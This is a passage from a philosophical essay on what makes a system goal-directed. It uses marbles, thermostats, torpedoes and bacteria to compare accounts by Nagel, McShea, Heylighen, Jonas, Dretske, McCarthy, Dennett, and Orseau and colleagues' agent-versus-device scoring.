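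Bedau himself thinks the marble's behaviour has no value for anyone or anything. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ. The physics would be the same, but the organ would belong to a goal-directed system because its behaviour would be good for the creature. A thermostat passes this test because it benefits the people in the house. If they move out and the thermostat goes on heating the empty rooms, it is less clear whether it is still pursuing a goal, since its switching hasn't changed.

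### Guidance by a larger field

In 2012, the biologist Daniel McShea stopped looking for a definition and asked what structure goal-directed systems have in common. Babcock and McShea (2023) describe his answer, which they call field theory, in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*. A goal-directed entity moves inside a larger physical structure, or "field", that guides it from wherever it is. For a bacterium the field is the gradient of a nutrient in the water, and for a torpedo it is the sound spreading from the ship. Because the field extends over a large area, the entity can find its way from many starting points and recover from many disturbances. In this theory, persistence and plasticity are therefore typical signs of goal-directedness but do not define it.

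Babcock and McShea insist that the guidance is always external. The bacterium's internal machinery is crucial, but it contains no information about which way the food lies. This usefully corrects the idea that everything important about a goal is inside the device. But external guidance alone doesn't determine which way the entity will go. Given the same sound, a torpedo wired to turn away from noise would head in the opposite direction from one wired to turn toward it. Likewise, a thermostat's response to the air in the room depends on its dial.

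Field theory doesn't clearly exclude the marble either. Babcock and McShea count gravity as a field, and one of their examples is a billiard ball that gravity directs into a pocket. If that counts as the relevant kind of guidance, gravity also seems to guide the marble to the bottom of the bowl.

Lee and McShea also propose a way to measure persistence and plasticity. Suppose that an entity makes N moves, of which G bring it closer to the goal, and that an entity moving at random would get closer with probability R. Then persistence is

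P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

This measure is 0 for an entity that does no better than chance and 1 for one that never moves away from the goal. Plasticity is Q = 1/S, where S is the slope of the line that relates the length of an entity's path to its starting distance from the goal. An entity that always takes the straight route has S = 1, so Q is also 1.

Lee and McShea applied this to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. In one stretch of the channel, 14,510 of 27,803 moves, about 52%, went toward the higher concentration. Random movement would give 50%, so persistence was only 0.04. Plasticity was 0.71 for one choice of finish line. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touch, 40 times. The person's persistence was mostly much higher, reaching 0.48 close to the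 source, but plasticity was only 0.18. Lee and McShea rightly warn against using these numbers to rank the two species, because the tasks were so different. They take the results to suggest that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

A marble in a bowl of honey would outscore both. It creeps straight to the bottom without ever moving away from it, so it scores 1 on each measure. Measuring persistence and plasticity more precisely therefore won't exclude the marble. This doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who set no threshold and offer the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed.

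### Work against equilibrium

Francis Heylighen and his colleagues in Brussels use energy to distinguish the marble from systems that pursue goals. Busseniers and colleagues point out that a ball at the bottom of a pit is at a natural equilibrium, while bacteria and people need active work and a continuing supply of energy to reach and keep the end states they pursue. In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen (2022) therefore interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor. An attractor is a state or set of states that a system moves toward from a range of starting points. He argues that this interpretation explains plasticity, persistence and negative feedback together.

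One can apply the test by cutting off the energy. The marble stays where it is, but a heated room begins to cool. The test also distinguishes the heated room from the unheated one, although their equations in the previous section had the same form.

But it lets in too much. Imagine that the thermostat is missing and the heater is stuck on, supplying 4 degrees per hour whatever happens. With 0 °C outside, the room's temperature obeys

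dT/dt = −0.2T + 4 = −0.2(T − 20)

so the room settles at 20 °C from any starting temperature and returns there after any brief disturbance. It is also far from equilibrium and uses energy all the time. Bedau's whirlpool in a draining bath, which lasts only while water keeps flowing in, raises a similar doubt.

Busseniers and colleagues answer this by also requiring actions that deal with disturbances. A sailing boat can zigzag against the wind, while a leaf goes wherever the wind blows. The stuck heater does nothing different when the room gets colder, so it fails. However, the heater is now excluded mainly because it lacks feedback, and feedback is easy to find. They mention predators and prey. More foxes leave fewer rabbits, and fewer rabbits then support fewer foxes. If keeping something stable in this way is enough for having a goal, the foxes and rabbits together have a goal concerning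 the number of foxes, which is hard to believe.

### Accepting the ball

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move from a broad range of configurations into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The definition is meant to capture what a computer program that solves an equation has in common with a team of people who build a house. A ball rolling in a valley also meets it, though only to "a weak degree".

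The definition excludes some things. If somebody moves one of several billiard balls bouncing around a table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A nudged satellite stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no tendency to bring spilled water back.

A program that finds the square root of two by stepping downhill on the curve (x² − 2)² passes the test. If somebody overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it works its way back, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Flint is wrong to claim that it works from any starting number, because a negative estimate leads to −√2 and a very large one makes the steps grow without limit. These failures illustrate Flint's more general point that every such system can reach its target only from a limited range of starting points.

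On this view the marble and the thermostat differ in degree. Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier on the slope stops the ball on its own, but a capable robot lifts it over. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of interference, so it is a stronger optimizing system.

Flint also asks how easily one can give a system a new target. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it push the ball to the top of the valley, whereas generally no tiny change to the valley would make the ball roll somewhere else. This is probably the most promising way to separate the marble from the thermostat. One can turn a thermostat's dial without altering its sensor, heater or wiring, but to move the marble's resting place, one has to tilt or reshape the surface that pushes it. But ease of retargeting can't be all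 there is to having a goal, because a thermostat would then be a better example of goal-directedness than a tree. Flint points out that to make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, one would have to change the genes in all its cells.

### Goals that don't exist, and too many goals

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that if goal-directed behaviour requires corrective signals from the goal, then searches for the philosopher's stone and the Holy Grail had no goal, since an object that doesn't exist can't send signals. Lee and McShea report that Ehring raised a related objection to Nagel's account in 1984. Nagel required a system to be capable of finding the combination of adjustments that achieves its goal, so on his account a system can't have an impossible goal.

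The obvious reply is that the goal is a stored set point, not an outside object. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes a control system's goals as states of affairs that the system tries to achieve and maintain, and a state of affairs need not exist yet. This fits the thermostat, whose set point stays at 20 °C even if the room never reaches that temperature. The reply also solves Bedau's problem about faults, because a thermostat set to 20 °C that holds the room at 23 °C is failing to reach its set point.

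The reply works less well for the alchemist. He may compare each new substance with a mental description of the stone, but he learns only that the substance isn't the stone. The comparison doesn't give him a gap that he can gradually reduce.

A torpedo needn't store any information about the ship it is fired at. Suppose it steers until the noise is equally loud at its two microphones. Its set point is then a loudness difference of zero, which a noisy decoy can satisfy while the ship escapes. Most people would say that the torpedo missed its goal.

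The bacterium is a harder case still. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction, and its runs are longer when the concentration of an attractant is rising. This description includes no stored target concentration. The bacteria also can't metabolise the chemical used in Lee and McShea's data, so if their goal was food, they were swimming toward food that wasn't there.

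The body also doesn't have to store the 90% figure to keep the blood at that level. If the kidneys remove more water as the blood gets more watery, and the muscles release less, the level settles where the two rates balance. If we say that the set point is implicit in how the organs respond, it is hard to deny that the shape of a bowl implicitly stores the position of its lowest point. An implicit set point therefore doesn't seem to distinguish the body from a marble settling in a bowl.

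Scheffler's other difficulty is that the same movement is consistent with many goals. A torpedo heading for a ship is also heading for the ship's engine room and for the water just in front of the hull, and it approaches all three persistently and from many starting points. Lee and McShea's measurements show the problem in practice. They got a plasticity of 0.71 using an arbitrary finish line in the channel and 0.50 using another farther up the gradient. Neither number shows which line, if any, the bacteria were trying to reach.

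Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. If a lamp warms the thermostat's sensor, the heater stays off and the room gets cold while the sensor remains warm. So the device regulates its sensor's temperature, and it regulates the room's temperature only while the two match. A stored set point also narrows the choice, because it applies to a particular measured quantity. But the goal that remains is to keep the sensor at 20 °C, which differs from the householder's goal of a warm room.

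### The tests applied to five cases

The pendulum is an ordinary one that friction brings to rest. Where an author didn't discuss a case, the entry follows from their test as stated.

| Test | Ball in a bowl | Pendulum | Thermostat | Homing torpedo | Bacterium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plasticity (Braithwaite) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Directive correlation (Sommerhoff) | Borderline: is the bowl's push a response? | Borderline, for the same reason | Passes | Passes | Passes |
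| Disturbance and correction independent (Nagel, literal reading) | Fails | Fails | Fails while it is working | Fails while it is working | Fails while it is working |
| Independent apart from what the system itself brings about (Nagel, 1977) | Borderline: Nagel excludes it, but Bedau argues that it passes | Borderline, for the same reason | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Guidance by a larger field (Babcock and McShea) | Borderline: gravity is a field | Borderline, for the same reason | Borderline: the dial is inside the device | Passes | Passes |
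| Far-from-equilibrium attractor kept by active work (Heylighen) | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Optimizing system (Flint) | Passes weakly | Passes weakly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stored set point | Fails, unless shape counts as storage | Fails, with the same proviso | Passes | Borderline: it stores a balance of sound and no ship | Borderline: no stored target concentration |

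## Is the goal the thermostat's own or its designer's?

Someone who buys a thermostat wants a warm house, and the company that made it wants to sell thermostats, but neither wish is inside the device. Even if a stored set point distinguishes a thermostat from a marble in a bowl, the goal may belong to the people who design and use thermostats.

The philosopher Hans Jonas raised this objection to cybernetics in the early 1950s. He did not dispute its use in engineering feedback systems, but he argued, as Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology* (2023), that it failed as a theory of purpose in living things.

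Jonas imagined a torpedo steered by a human pilot, who has the purpose of hitting a ship and uses the torpedo as an instrument. Suppose sensors and a regulator replace the pilot and steer just as well. As Sachs reconstructs his view, Jonas thinks the regulator is only another mechanical part, as unable as the rest to hold off its own decay, so it does not take on the pilot's purpose. He thinks the torpedo as a whole has no purpose of its own either, and only carries out the purpose of the people who launched it.

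Jonas thought organisms differ from thermostats because they have needs. He wrote of the "needful freedom" of an organism, which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings but can do so only by taking things from them. A hungry animal looks for food and will die if it finds none. If a thermostat fails and the house freezes, the householder suffers, but the thermostat is no worse off. Feedback might be necessary for the kind of purpose an animal has, but Jonas denied that it could ever be sufficient, because it doesn't explain why the result matters to the system.

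The appeal to need makes this objection better than the objection that machines have designers. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to move sheep, but a sheepdog also gets hungry and looks for food. So a thing can exist for somebody else's purpose and still have purposes of its own. Jonas can accept this because the dog, unlike the torpedo, has something to lose.

He is less convincing about how we know that organisms have needs. "Life can only be known by life," he wrote. An observer who knew all the laws of physics, and nothing else, would see only particles that came together for a while and then separated. We recognise a living individual, according to Jonas, because we are living bodies ourselves. Villalobos and Ward, two critics whom Sachs discusses, call this "an antiscientific anthropomorphism". But one can keep the idea of need without this theory of how we detect it. A microbiologist can find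 out that a bacterium dies without sugar, and doesn't have to have felt hunger to do so. (Whether need brings feeling with it is a separate question.)

### The engineer's reply

An engineer can answer that a loop works the same way wherever its set point came from. In the equation for the heated room, the set point *r* is just a number. A householder or a stranger might have turned the dial to 20 °C, or a falling object might have knocked it there. In each case the room settles at 18 °C when it is 0 °C outside, and the heating bill is the same.

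This is correct. The earlier example of a lamp that warms the sensor also shows that a loop can maintain something neither its designer nor its user wanted, so the loop's goal isn't simply theirs.

But the reply doesn't answer Jonas, because he could accept every prediction about the room and still ask whether anything is at stake for the device. Answering him requires an account of what would make a goal the system's own.

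### Selection and design

Some philosophers explain a thing's function by its history. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the switch in a thermostat is there because it turns on a heater when the room is cold. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) repeats a well-known counterexample. If a gas hose leaks and the fumes poison anyone who comes to mend it, the leak persists because of this effect, but poisoning repairers is not its function. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan in 1984, therefore required a history of selection. Hearts have such a history because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners leave descendants.

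These are theories of function, and a heart has a function without being an agent. They can be extended to goals by defining a system's goal as the end state that its control mechanism exists to bring about. Selection or design then determines what the goal is. Natural selection has no wishes, so a goal it produces has nobody else to belong to, but a thermostat's goal could belong to its designer, who does have wishes.

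Looking to the past has the advantage of explaining failure. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, mentions the apparatus that Samuel Langley built to launch his flying machine. The laws of physics made it impossible for the apparatus to provide the intended lift, but providing that lift was still its purpose. We could not identify that purpose from the apparatus's actual behaviour.

It is less clear that selection can supply a standard the way Langley's intentions did. Bauer quotes William James, who argued that survival counts as an end only for an onlooker who treats it as one. Some lineages last and others die out, but calling the lasting ones successes is a further judgment. Moreno and Mossio, theorists of biology whom Sachs follows, object that selection comes too late, because organisms must already be doing things before selection can act on them.

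### Systems that maintain themselves

Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their colleagues look instead at what a system is doing now. Their theory, as Sachs describes it, starts with constraints, which are causes that limit what the matter and energy in a system can do. A cell membrane is a constraint because it keeps molecules from drifting away, and so is a water pipe. A system has "closure" if each of its constraints depends on at least one of the others and helps to sustain at least one other. Sustaining the constraints takes energy, so the system must also be open to a supply of food or fuel.

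A system with both closure and openness has a goal, its own continued existence. The goal is the system's own because its activity helps produce the conditions that make the activity possible. Sachs argues that this accounts for what Jonas calls "needful freedom" without appealing to inner experience. Closure protects the organism from many changes outside it, and openness makes it depend on what it takes in.

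The theory has to exclude simpler things that also keep themselves going. A thin layer of liquid heated from below can form a regular pattern of currents, called Bénard cells. The pattern constrains the liquid's movement but does nothing to keep the burner lit, whereas a bacterium absorbs food and repairs its own membrane. A candle flame is harder to exclude because it melts the wax that rises up the wick and burns, so it supplies some of its own fuel. Sachs admits in a note that it isn't entirely clear why extra constraints should make the difference.

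An ordinary thermostat plainly fails this test. A heating system with frost protection comes slightly closer to passing, since it preserves the pipes that carry its heat by firing the boiler when they are about to freeze. But it doesn't make or repair the boiler, the sensor or the dial, and depends on a plumber for that.

The Pacific salmon is a more serious problem. It swims upstream, spawns and dies, so the goal it pursues at the end of its life isn't its own continued existence. A defender can reply that the lineage still maintains itself. But then the explanation of the fish's goal again depends on its ancestors, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

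### Who sets the set point?

William T. Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, thought the important question was where the set point comes from. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) complained that a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of life scientists. The arrow labelled "input" stood for the set point, but psychologists took it for a stimulus to the senses. Engineers drew the set point as coming from outside because people operate machines by setting them. In an organism, internal processes determine the set point, and Powers wrote that another name for it is "purpose".

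He illustrated this with a common laboratory task, in which a person moves a control to keep a cursor next to a mark on a screen. The person could just as easily keep the cursor a fixed distance to one side. The experimenter would record this as an error but would have no dial to correct it. He or she could only stop the experiment and persuade the person to aim at the mark.

Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, likewise considers the internal set point the chief difference between organisms and existing machines. He calls a thermostat "a teleological machine", but its user chooses the temperature. In an organism, some loops act on other loops instead of driving muscles directly, so a higher loop can adjust the set point of a lower one.

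But it seems wrong to make ownership depend on whether outsiders can change the set point. Yin allows that an experimenter might change an animal's set points by manipulating its nervous system. If a surgeon learned to adjust a rat's preferred temperature with a wire, it would be odd to conclude that untouched rats had lost a goal of their own because the surgeon could now adjust them too. Higher loops also can't explain every set point, because the highest loop has none above it. If genes fix the highest loop's set point, the explanation goes back to selection.

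### Four cases

The accounts are easiest to compare on particular systems, such as a thermostat from a shop and an exact copy that a storm assembles by chance in a scrapyard, connected to a heater and with its dial at 20 °C. The second case adapts the Swampman thought experiment, in which a perfect copy of a living person forms by chance in a swamp. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan among the philosophers whose theories Swampman challenges, because those theories make the content of a mental state depend partly on its history.

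In the third case, a second controller moves the thermostat's dial. Suppose the householder sets the second controller to 20 °C, and it raises the thermostat's set point until the room is that warm. With the heater from the earlier example, the set point has to be about 22.2 °C when it is 0 °C outside and 23.3 °C when it is −10 °C, and nobody chose either of these set points. The fourth case is a bacterium.

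| | Selection or design | Self-maintenance | Perceptual control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shop-bought thermostat** | It has a goal, which its designers gave it. | It has no goal of its own, because other people make and repair it. | It has a set point, but the user chooses it. |
| **Chance copy** | It has no goal, at least until somebody puts it to use. | It has no goal of its own, for the same reason as the shop-bought one: it does not produce or repair its parts. | It has a set point, but neither a user nor a higher loop chose it. |
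| **Thermostat with a second controller** | It has a goal, which the designers of the whole arrangement gave it. | Neither the thermostat nor the pair has a goal of its own. | Its set point comes from outside the thermostat but from inside the pair. The user still chooses the upper one. |
| **Bacterium** | It has a goal, which comes from selection. | It has a goal of its own, which is to continue existing. | Unclear. No user sets it, but there may be no higher loop either. |

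The chance copy has the same parts as the shop-bought thermostat and holds a room at the same temperature. But if one of its wires breaks, nothing has malfunctioned on the historical view, because the copy was never supposed to heat anything. If a householder takes it home and relies on it, it acquires a function without any physical change. That may be acceptable for "function", which often depends on how people use things, but it is strange for "goal", since the copy was already correcting the temperature in the scrapyard.

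The second controller shows that perceptual control theory needs a way to decide where a system ends. If we consider the thermostat alone, its set point comes from outside, just as it would if a person set it. If we count the two controllers as one system, 22.2 °C becomes an internal set point, which a higher loop adjusts as the weather changes. The physical arrangement is the same under both descriptions. Even if we count them as one system, the same question arises one level up, because a person still chose the 20 °C.

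The selection and self-maintenance views also differ about bacteria. A bacterium that formed by chance would have no history of selection, but without food it would run out of energy as quickly as any other, so self-maintenance seems the better guide here. The *E. coli* discussed earlier swam toward a chemical they couldn't metabolise. Selection can explain why this was a mistake, if swimming up such gradients usually brought their ancestors food. Self-maintenance implies only that the swimming did nothing to keep the bacteria alive, and it is harder to conclude from this that they were looking for food.

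### Dretske's stricter demand

The philosopher Fred Dretske required more of an agent than a goal with the right source. In a 1999 article, which Bauer quotes, he wrote that "the thinking must explain the doing". An inner state must cause the agent's behaviour, and must do so because of what the state means.

This requirement is difficult to satisfy. A thermostat's metal strip bends as the room cools, and the bend closes a switch. Bending the strip with a finger would close the same switch. The switch seems to close only because of the strip's shape, not because of what the shape indicates. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's 1990 description of the widespread materialist view that meaning is irrelevant in this way even in people.

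Dretske's answer was learning. Butlin gives the example of a bird that pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. One of the bird's visual states occurs when red pellets are in front of it, so pecking in that state gets rewarded, and the bird comes to peck whenever the state occurs. The correlation between the state and the pellets therefore helps to explain why the state now causes pecking. Dretske took this to be enough for the state to represent red pellets and for the pecking to be an action.

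In a thermostat, the strip's shape also varies with the temperature, and this explains why the strip operates the switch. But the explanation depends on the engineer, who knew about the correlation and wired the strip accordingly, while the thermostat itself learned nothing. Dretske could therefore accept that the strip has the job of indicating temperature, as he did in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), without accepting that the thermostat acts on a thought. For a similar reason, he excluded the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it changes colour "in order to" attract pollinators, but the individual plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came.

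Daniel Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning when evolution or design could also establish it. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement that it come from learning but admits that this needs more justification. Pointing out that thermostats would otherwise count as agents would not be a satisfying defense on its own, because the dispute is about whether they are agents.

Butlin also thinks that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, meets them because its inner states come to produce the label "panda" through their correlation with pictures of pandas, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin therefore requires the learning to be sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, so that a system comes to do one thing because doing so makes a later result possible.

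A thermostat that learns could pass even this test. Suppose it tries switching the heater on at different times before dawn, and keeps the timings that leave the house closest to 20 °C over the whole morning. It learns to heat a cold house at five because of what its sensor will read at seven. Its designers chose what counts as a good result, but they did not wire in the connection between a cold reading at five and the heater. An ordinary thermostat fails these tests because its connections are fixed. The learning thermostat still wouldn't need a warm house for its own survival, so its learning would not answer Jonas's objection.

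### Having a goal and having one's own

"The thermostat has a goal" and "the thermostat has a goal of its own" are different claims. The first concerns what the loop maintains, and an engineer can test it by opening a window or warming the sensor. The second requires an explanation of why the goal belongs to the thermostat. The first claim can be true of a shop-bought thermostat even when the second is false on all three accounts.

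Much of the disagreement between Jonas and the engineers disappears once we separate their claims. The torpedo steers toward the ship by correcting its own course, as the engineer says, but it has no need to sink anything, as Jonas says. We also don't have to explain how the pilot's purpose passed into the regulator, because the new loop has an end state of its own kind, such as equal noise at two microphones, while the purpose of sinking the ship remains with the people who launched the torpedo. The chance copy really does regulate the room, although nobody designed it to.

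People can still disagree about whether a marble in a bowl has a goal at all, whoever would own it. Biologists and philosophers who agree that a bacterium's goals are its own can still disagree about whether selection or present need makes them so. That disagreement would become practical if engineers redesigned a bacterium to swim toward a pollutant that poisons it. The swimming would serve the engineers' purpose but work against the cell's survival. On the historical view, the design would have given the bacterium the goal of finding the pollutant. On the self-maintenance view, the bacterium's own goal would still be to stay alive, and swimming toward the pollutant would defeat that goal.

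## Is the goal in the system or in the observer's description?

Selection, self-maintenance and an internal set point are facts about a system and its history. Other writers start from the person describing the system. They hold that a thermostat has a goal if somebody can successfully describe it as having one, but it is hard to say what makes such a description successful.

### Three beliefs and a goal

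In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it is legitimate to ascribe a few beliefs to a thermostat. His example turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set point and off when it is a degree above. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on, what the weather is like, who won the battle of Waterloo or what it believes.

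McCarthy's general rule was that we may ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful if it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that engineers understand thermostats without mentioning beliefs, and he defended ascribing beliefs to them "partly as a provocation". But he saw a modest benefit in doing so, because the same three beliefs apply to all thermostats, even though they measure temperature in different ways.

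McCarthy's example of repair came from his own house. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. McCarthy would also say that a thermostat still knows whether the room is cold after somebody cuts its wires to the furnace, because describing it this way helps a repairer find the fault.

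McCarthy thought some ways of ascribing beliefs to a machine were better than others, and he proposed judging a whole set of beliefs at once. A good set changes sensibly as new observations come in, is reasonably consistent, and explains the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. A smaller set is better if it explains the behaviour equally well. The best set for a stone is empty, because beliefs wouldn't help to explain anything a stone does.

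McCarthy also doubted that two radically different sets of beliefs would ever do equally well for a system of practical interest. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. The comparison is less reassuring for thermostats than for people, because a device with three beliefs is like a very short message. McCarthy offered a second reading, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he said it wasn't clear which reading was better.

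### Searle and the "hunk of metal on the wall"

The philosopher John Searle quoted McCarthy's remark about thermostats as a warning in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). The paper is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols. His written answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

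Searle asserted, without argument, that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He said that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he thought it obvious that a "hunk of metal on the wall" has nothing of the kind. He explained that people talk as if it does because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally describe them in words that literally apply only to us.

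Part of Searle's objection misses McCarthy's point. Searle took him to imply that telephones, tape recorders and light switches have beliefs too, but McCarthy was talking about machines that can solve problems. McCarthy would also have agreed that a thermostat has no superstitions, but the fact that it lacks most of what human belief involves doesn't prove that it has nothing in common with a believer.

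Searle's other complaint is more serious. He argued that the difference between systems with minds and systems without them must be "intrinsic" to the systems. If it depended only on the observer, anyone could decide to treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He later tied understanding closely to consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, but the complaint about hurricanes doesn't depend on that. McCarthy's preference for small sets of beliefs begins to answer it, since attributing beliefs to a hurricane would make it harder to describe. But he deliberately left his criteria vague, so a determined observer could interpret them to get the answer they wanted.

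### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that an observer is involved but denied that this makes belief unreal. He distinguished three ways to predict what a system, such as a chess computer, will do. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) quotes him at length on them. From the physical stance, we predict the computer's next move from its parts and the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its makers intended and follow the steps of its program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. A chess opponent does this by assuming that the computer knows the rules and wants to win.

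The same method works for a thermostat. It ought to believe what its sensor indicates and want the temperature on its dial, so it will turn on the heater when the sensor reads 17 °C and the dial 20 °C. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, report that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the stance works.

Dennett thought it was a mistake to keep asking whether such a system really has beliefs, because in his view a believer is just a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance. He had also written that we treat some machines as rational because we find it "convenient, explanatory, pragmatically necessary for prediction". Critics could reasonably reply that convenience depends on who is predicting, since a heating engineer can predict a thermostat without attributing beliefs to it, while a child might need to attribute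 them.

Dennett put this objection to himself in a story about Martians. Suppose they are such good physicists that they can predict the stock market by following subatomic particles. They don't need the intentional stance to predict human beings, just as an engineer doesn't need it to predict a thermostat. If we have beliefs only when an observer needs the stance to predict us, then we have none from the Martians' point of view. Dennett called it "intolerable" that something should be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He answered that the Martians would be missing "something perfectly objective", namely patterns in human behaviour that support predictions and that we can describe only from the intentional stance.

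Martians could calculate the path of every molecule in ten thousand houses and correctly predict the temperature of each room after somebody opens a window. Some of the thermostats bend a strip of metal and others contain a chip, so the calculations for the two kinds would have little in common. But every working thermostat brings its room back toward the temperature set on its dial. This regularity exists whether or not a Martian notices it, and anyone who does notice it can predict how a thermostat will behave in a house they have never examined.

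So the pattern is real, but it's less clear that only the intentional stance can describe it. "The device drives the measured temperature toward a stored value" describes the same pattern without mentioning beliefs. Dennett's claim that only the intentional stance will do is more plausible for stockbrokers, because they can place the same order by telephone, by letter or with a nod, and nobody has found a comparable description of them in terms of stored values.

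Beim Graben discusses a test case in which physicists at Argonne National Laboratory floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres gathered into chains and then into snake-like structures. If a plastic bead stuck to one end of a snake, it swam about and picked up loose spheres, swimming faster as it grew. A journalist wrote that it "acts hungry". The physicists can explain all this by mechanics, electromagnetism and the flow of water, yet beim Graben finds it almost inevitable to describe the snakes in terms of beliefs and desires.

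A description can be inevitable without predicting well. We should expect a hungry snake to turn toward nearby spheres and go around obstacles, but beim Graben describes the snake's path as erratic. "It wants spheres" then predicts little more than that the snake picks up the spheres it runs into, which is also true of a magnet. To count this against describing the snake as hungry, we need a way to score descriptions by how well they predict, regardless of how vivid they are.

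### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues proposed such a score. In their terms, a "device" description directly gives the system's output for each input. An "agent" description gives a goal and leaves the reader to work out which outputs would best achieve it. "If the temperature is below the set point, start heating" describes a thermostat as a device. "Keep the temperature near the set point" describes it as an agent.

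Each description gets a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, so that one extra bit halves the weight. One then multiplies the weight by the probability that the description gave to what the system actually did, and adds up the results separately for devices and agents. If D is the total for devices and A the total for agents, and both kinds start with equal odds, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

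Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortest good description of a thermostat takes 20 bits whether we treat it as an agent or as a device, and that both descriptions predict its switching perfectly. If we ignore all the longer descriptions, the odds are even. A tie like this is why Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge". Watching it for another year wouldn't change the odds, because both descriptions predict the same switching.

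A falling stone is an easier case. Newton's laws might describe its path in 10 bits. "It wants to reach the ground" sounds shorter, but it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. If adding that information brings the agent description to 30 bits, the odds are 2^20, or about a million to one, in favor of the device description. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, the program that learned to play the board game go, is at the other extreme. Its device description is a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at go" predicts a lot of what it does.

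Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. For this test, they used simpler weights than those based on description length. A device chose its next move based on its last move and the contents of the square in front of it. An agent took the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The table converts their results into odds.

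| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to one |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to one |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | Agent | 100,000 to one |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to one |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach. A device that only reacts to the next square is unlikely to get there at all.

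Another path shows how much the result depends on which descriptions are available. The triangle first headed for the magenta balloon, then turned around and went to the green one. If an agent must keep a single goal, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device. If agents may occasionally change goals, the same path gives odds of about 700 trillion to one that it is an agent. Similarly, the triangle was classified as a device when it followed the walls, but "stay away from walls" was not one of the four goals an agent could have.

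The measure of simplicity matters as well. If any program counts as a device, one such device stores a goal and calculates the best way to reach it. The device description of an agent is therefore never longer than the description of its goal plus this one planning program, so the odds in favour of the agent can't rise above a fixed limit, however much evidence comes in. Orseau and colleagues also consider a measure that penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Because this measure counts planning time for devices but not for agents, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of a goal twice. For the invented thermostat, that change alone would turn even odds into a million to one for the device.

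### Reading beliefs from the inside

A score based on behaviour ignores how the system works. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine the system's internal workings. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a standard kind of decision problem in which an agent can't directly see the state of the world but receives signals about it and earns rewards for its actions.

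To interpret a machine in this way, an observer assigns each of its internal states a belief, which consists of probabilities for the hidden states of an imagined world. When the machine receives an input and changes state, the new state's belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives for the old belief and the new input. The machine's output in each state must also be the best action for somebody with that belief. Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with the decision problem an agent.

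In the worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that a hidden condition holds. If the machine is at 0.5 and receives the first of its two possible inputs, it moves to 0.648, the probability that Bayes' rule gives in the imagined world. The machine's output depends only on whether the number is below 0.1188, and this is the best policy for the problem.

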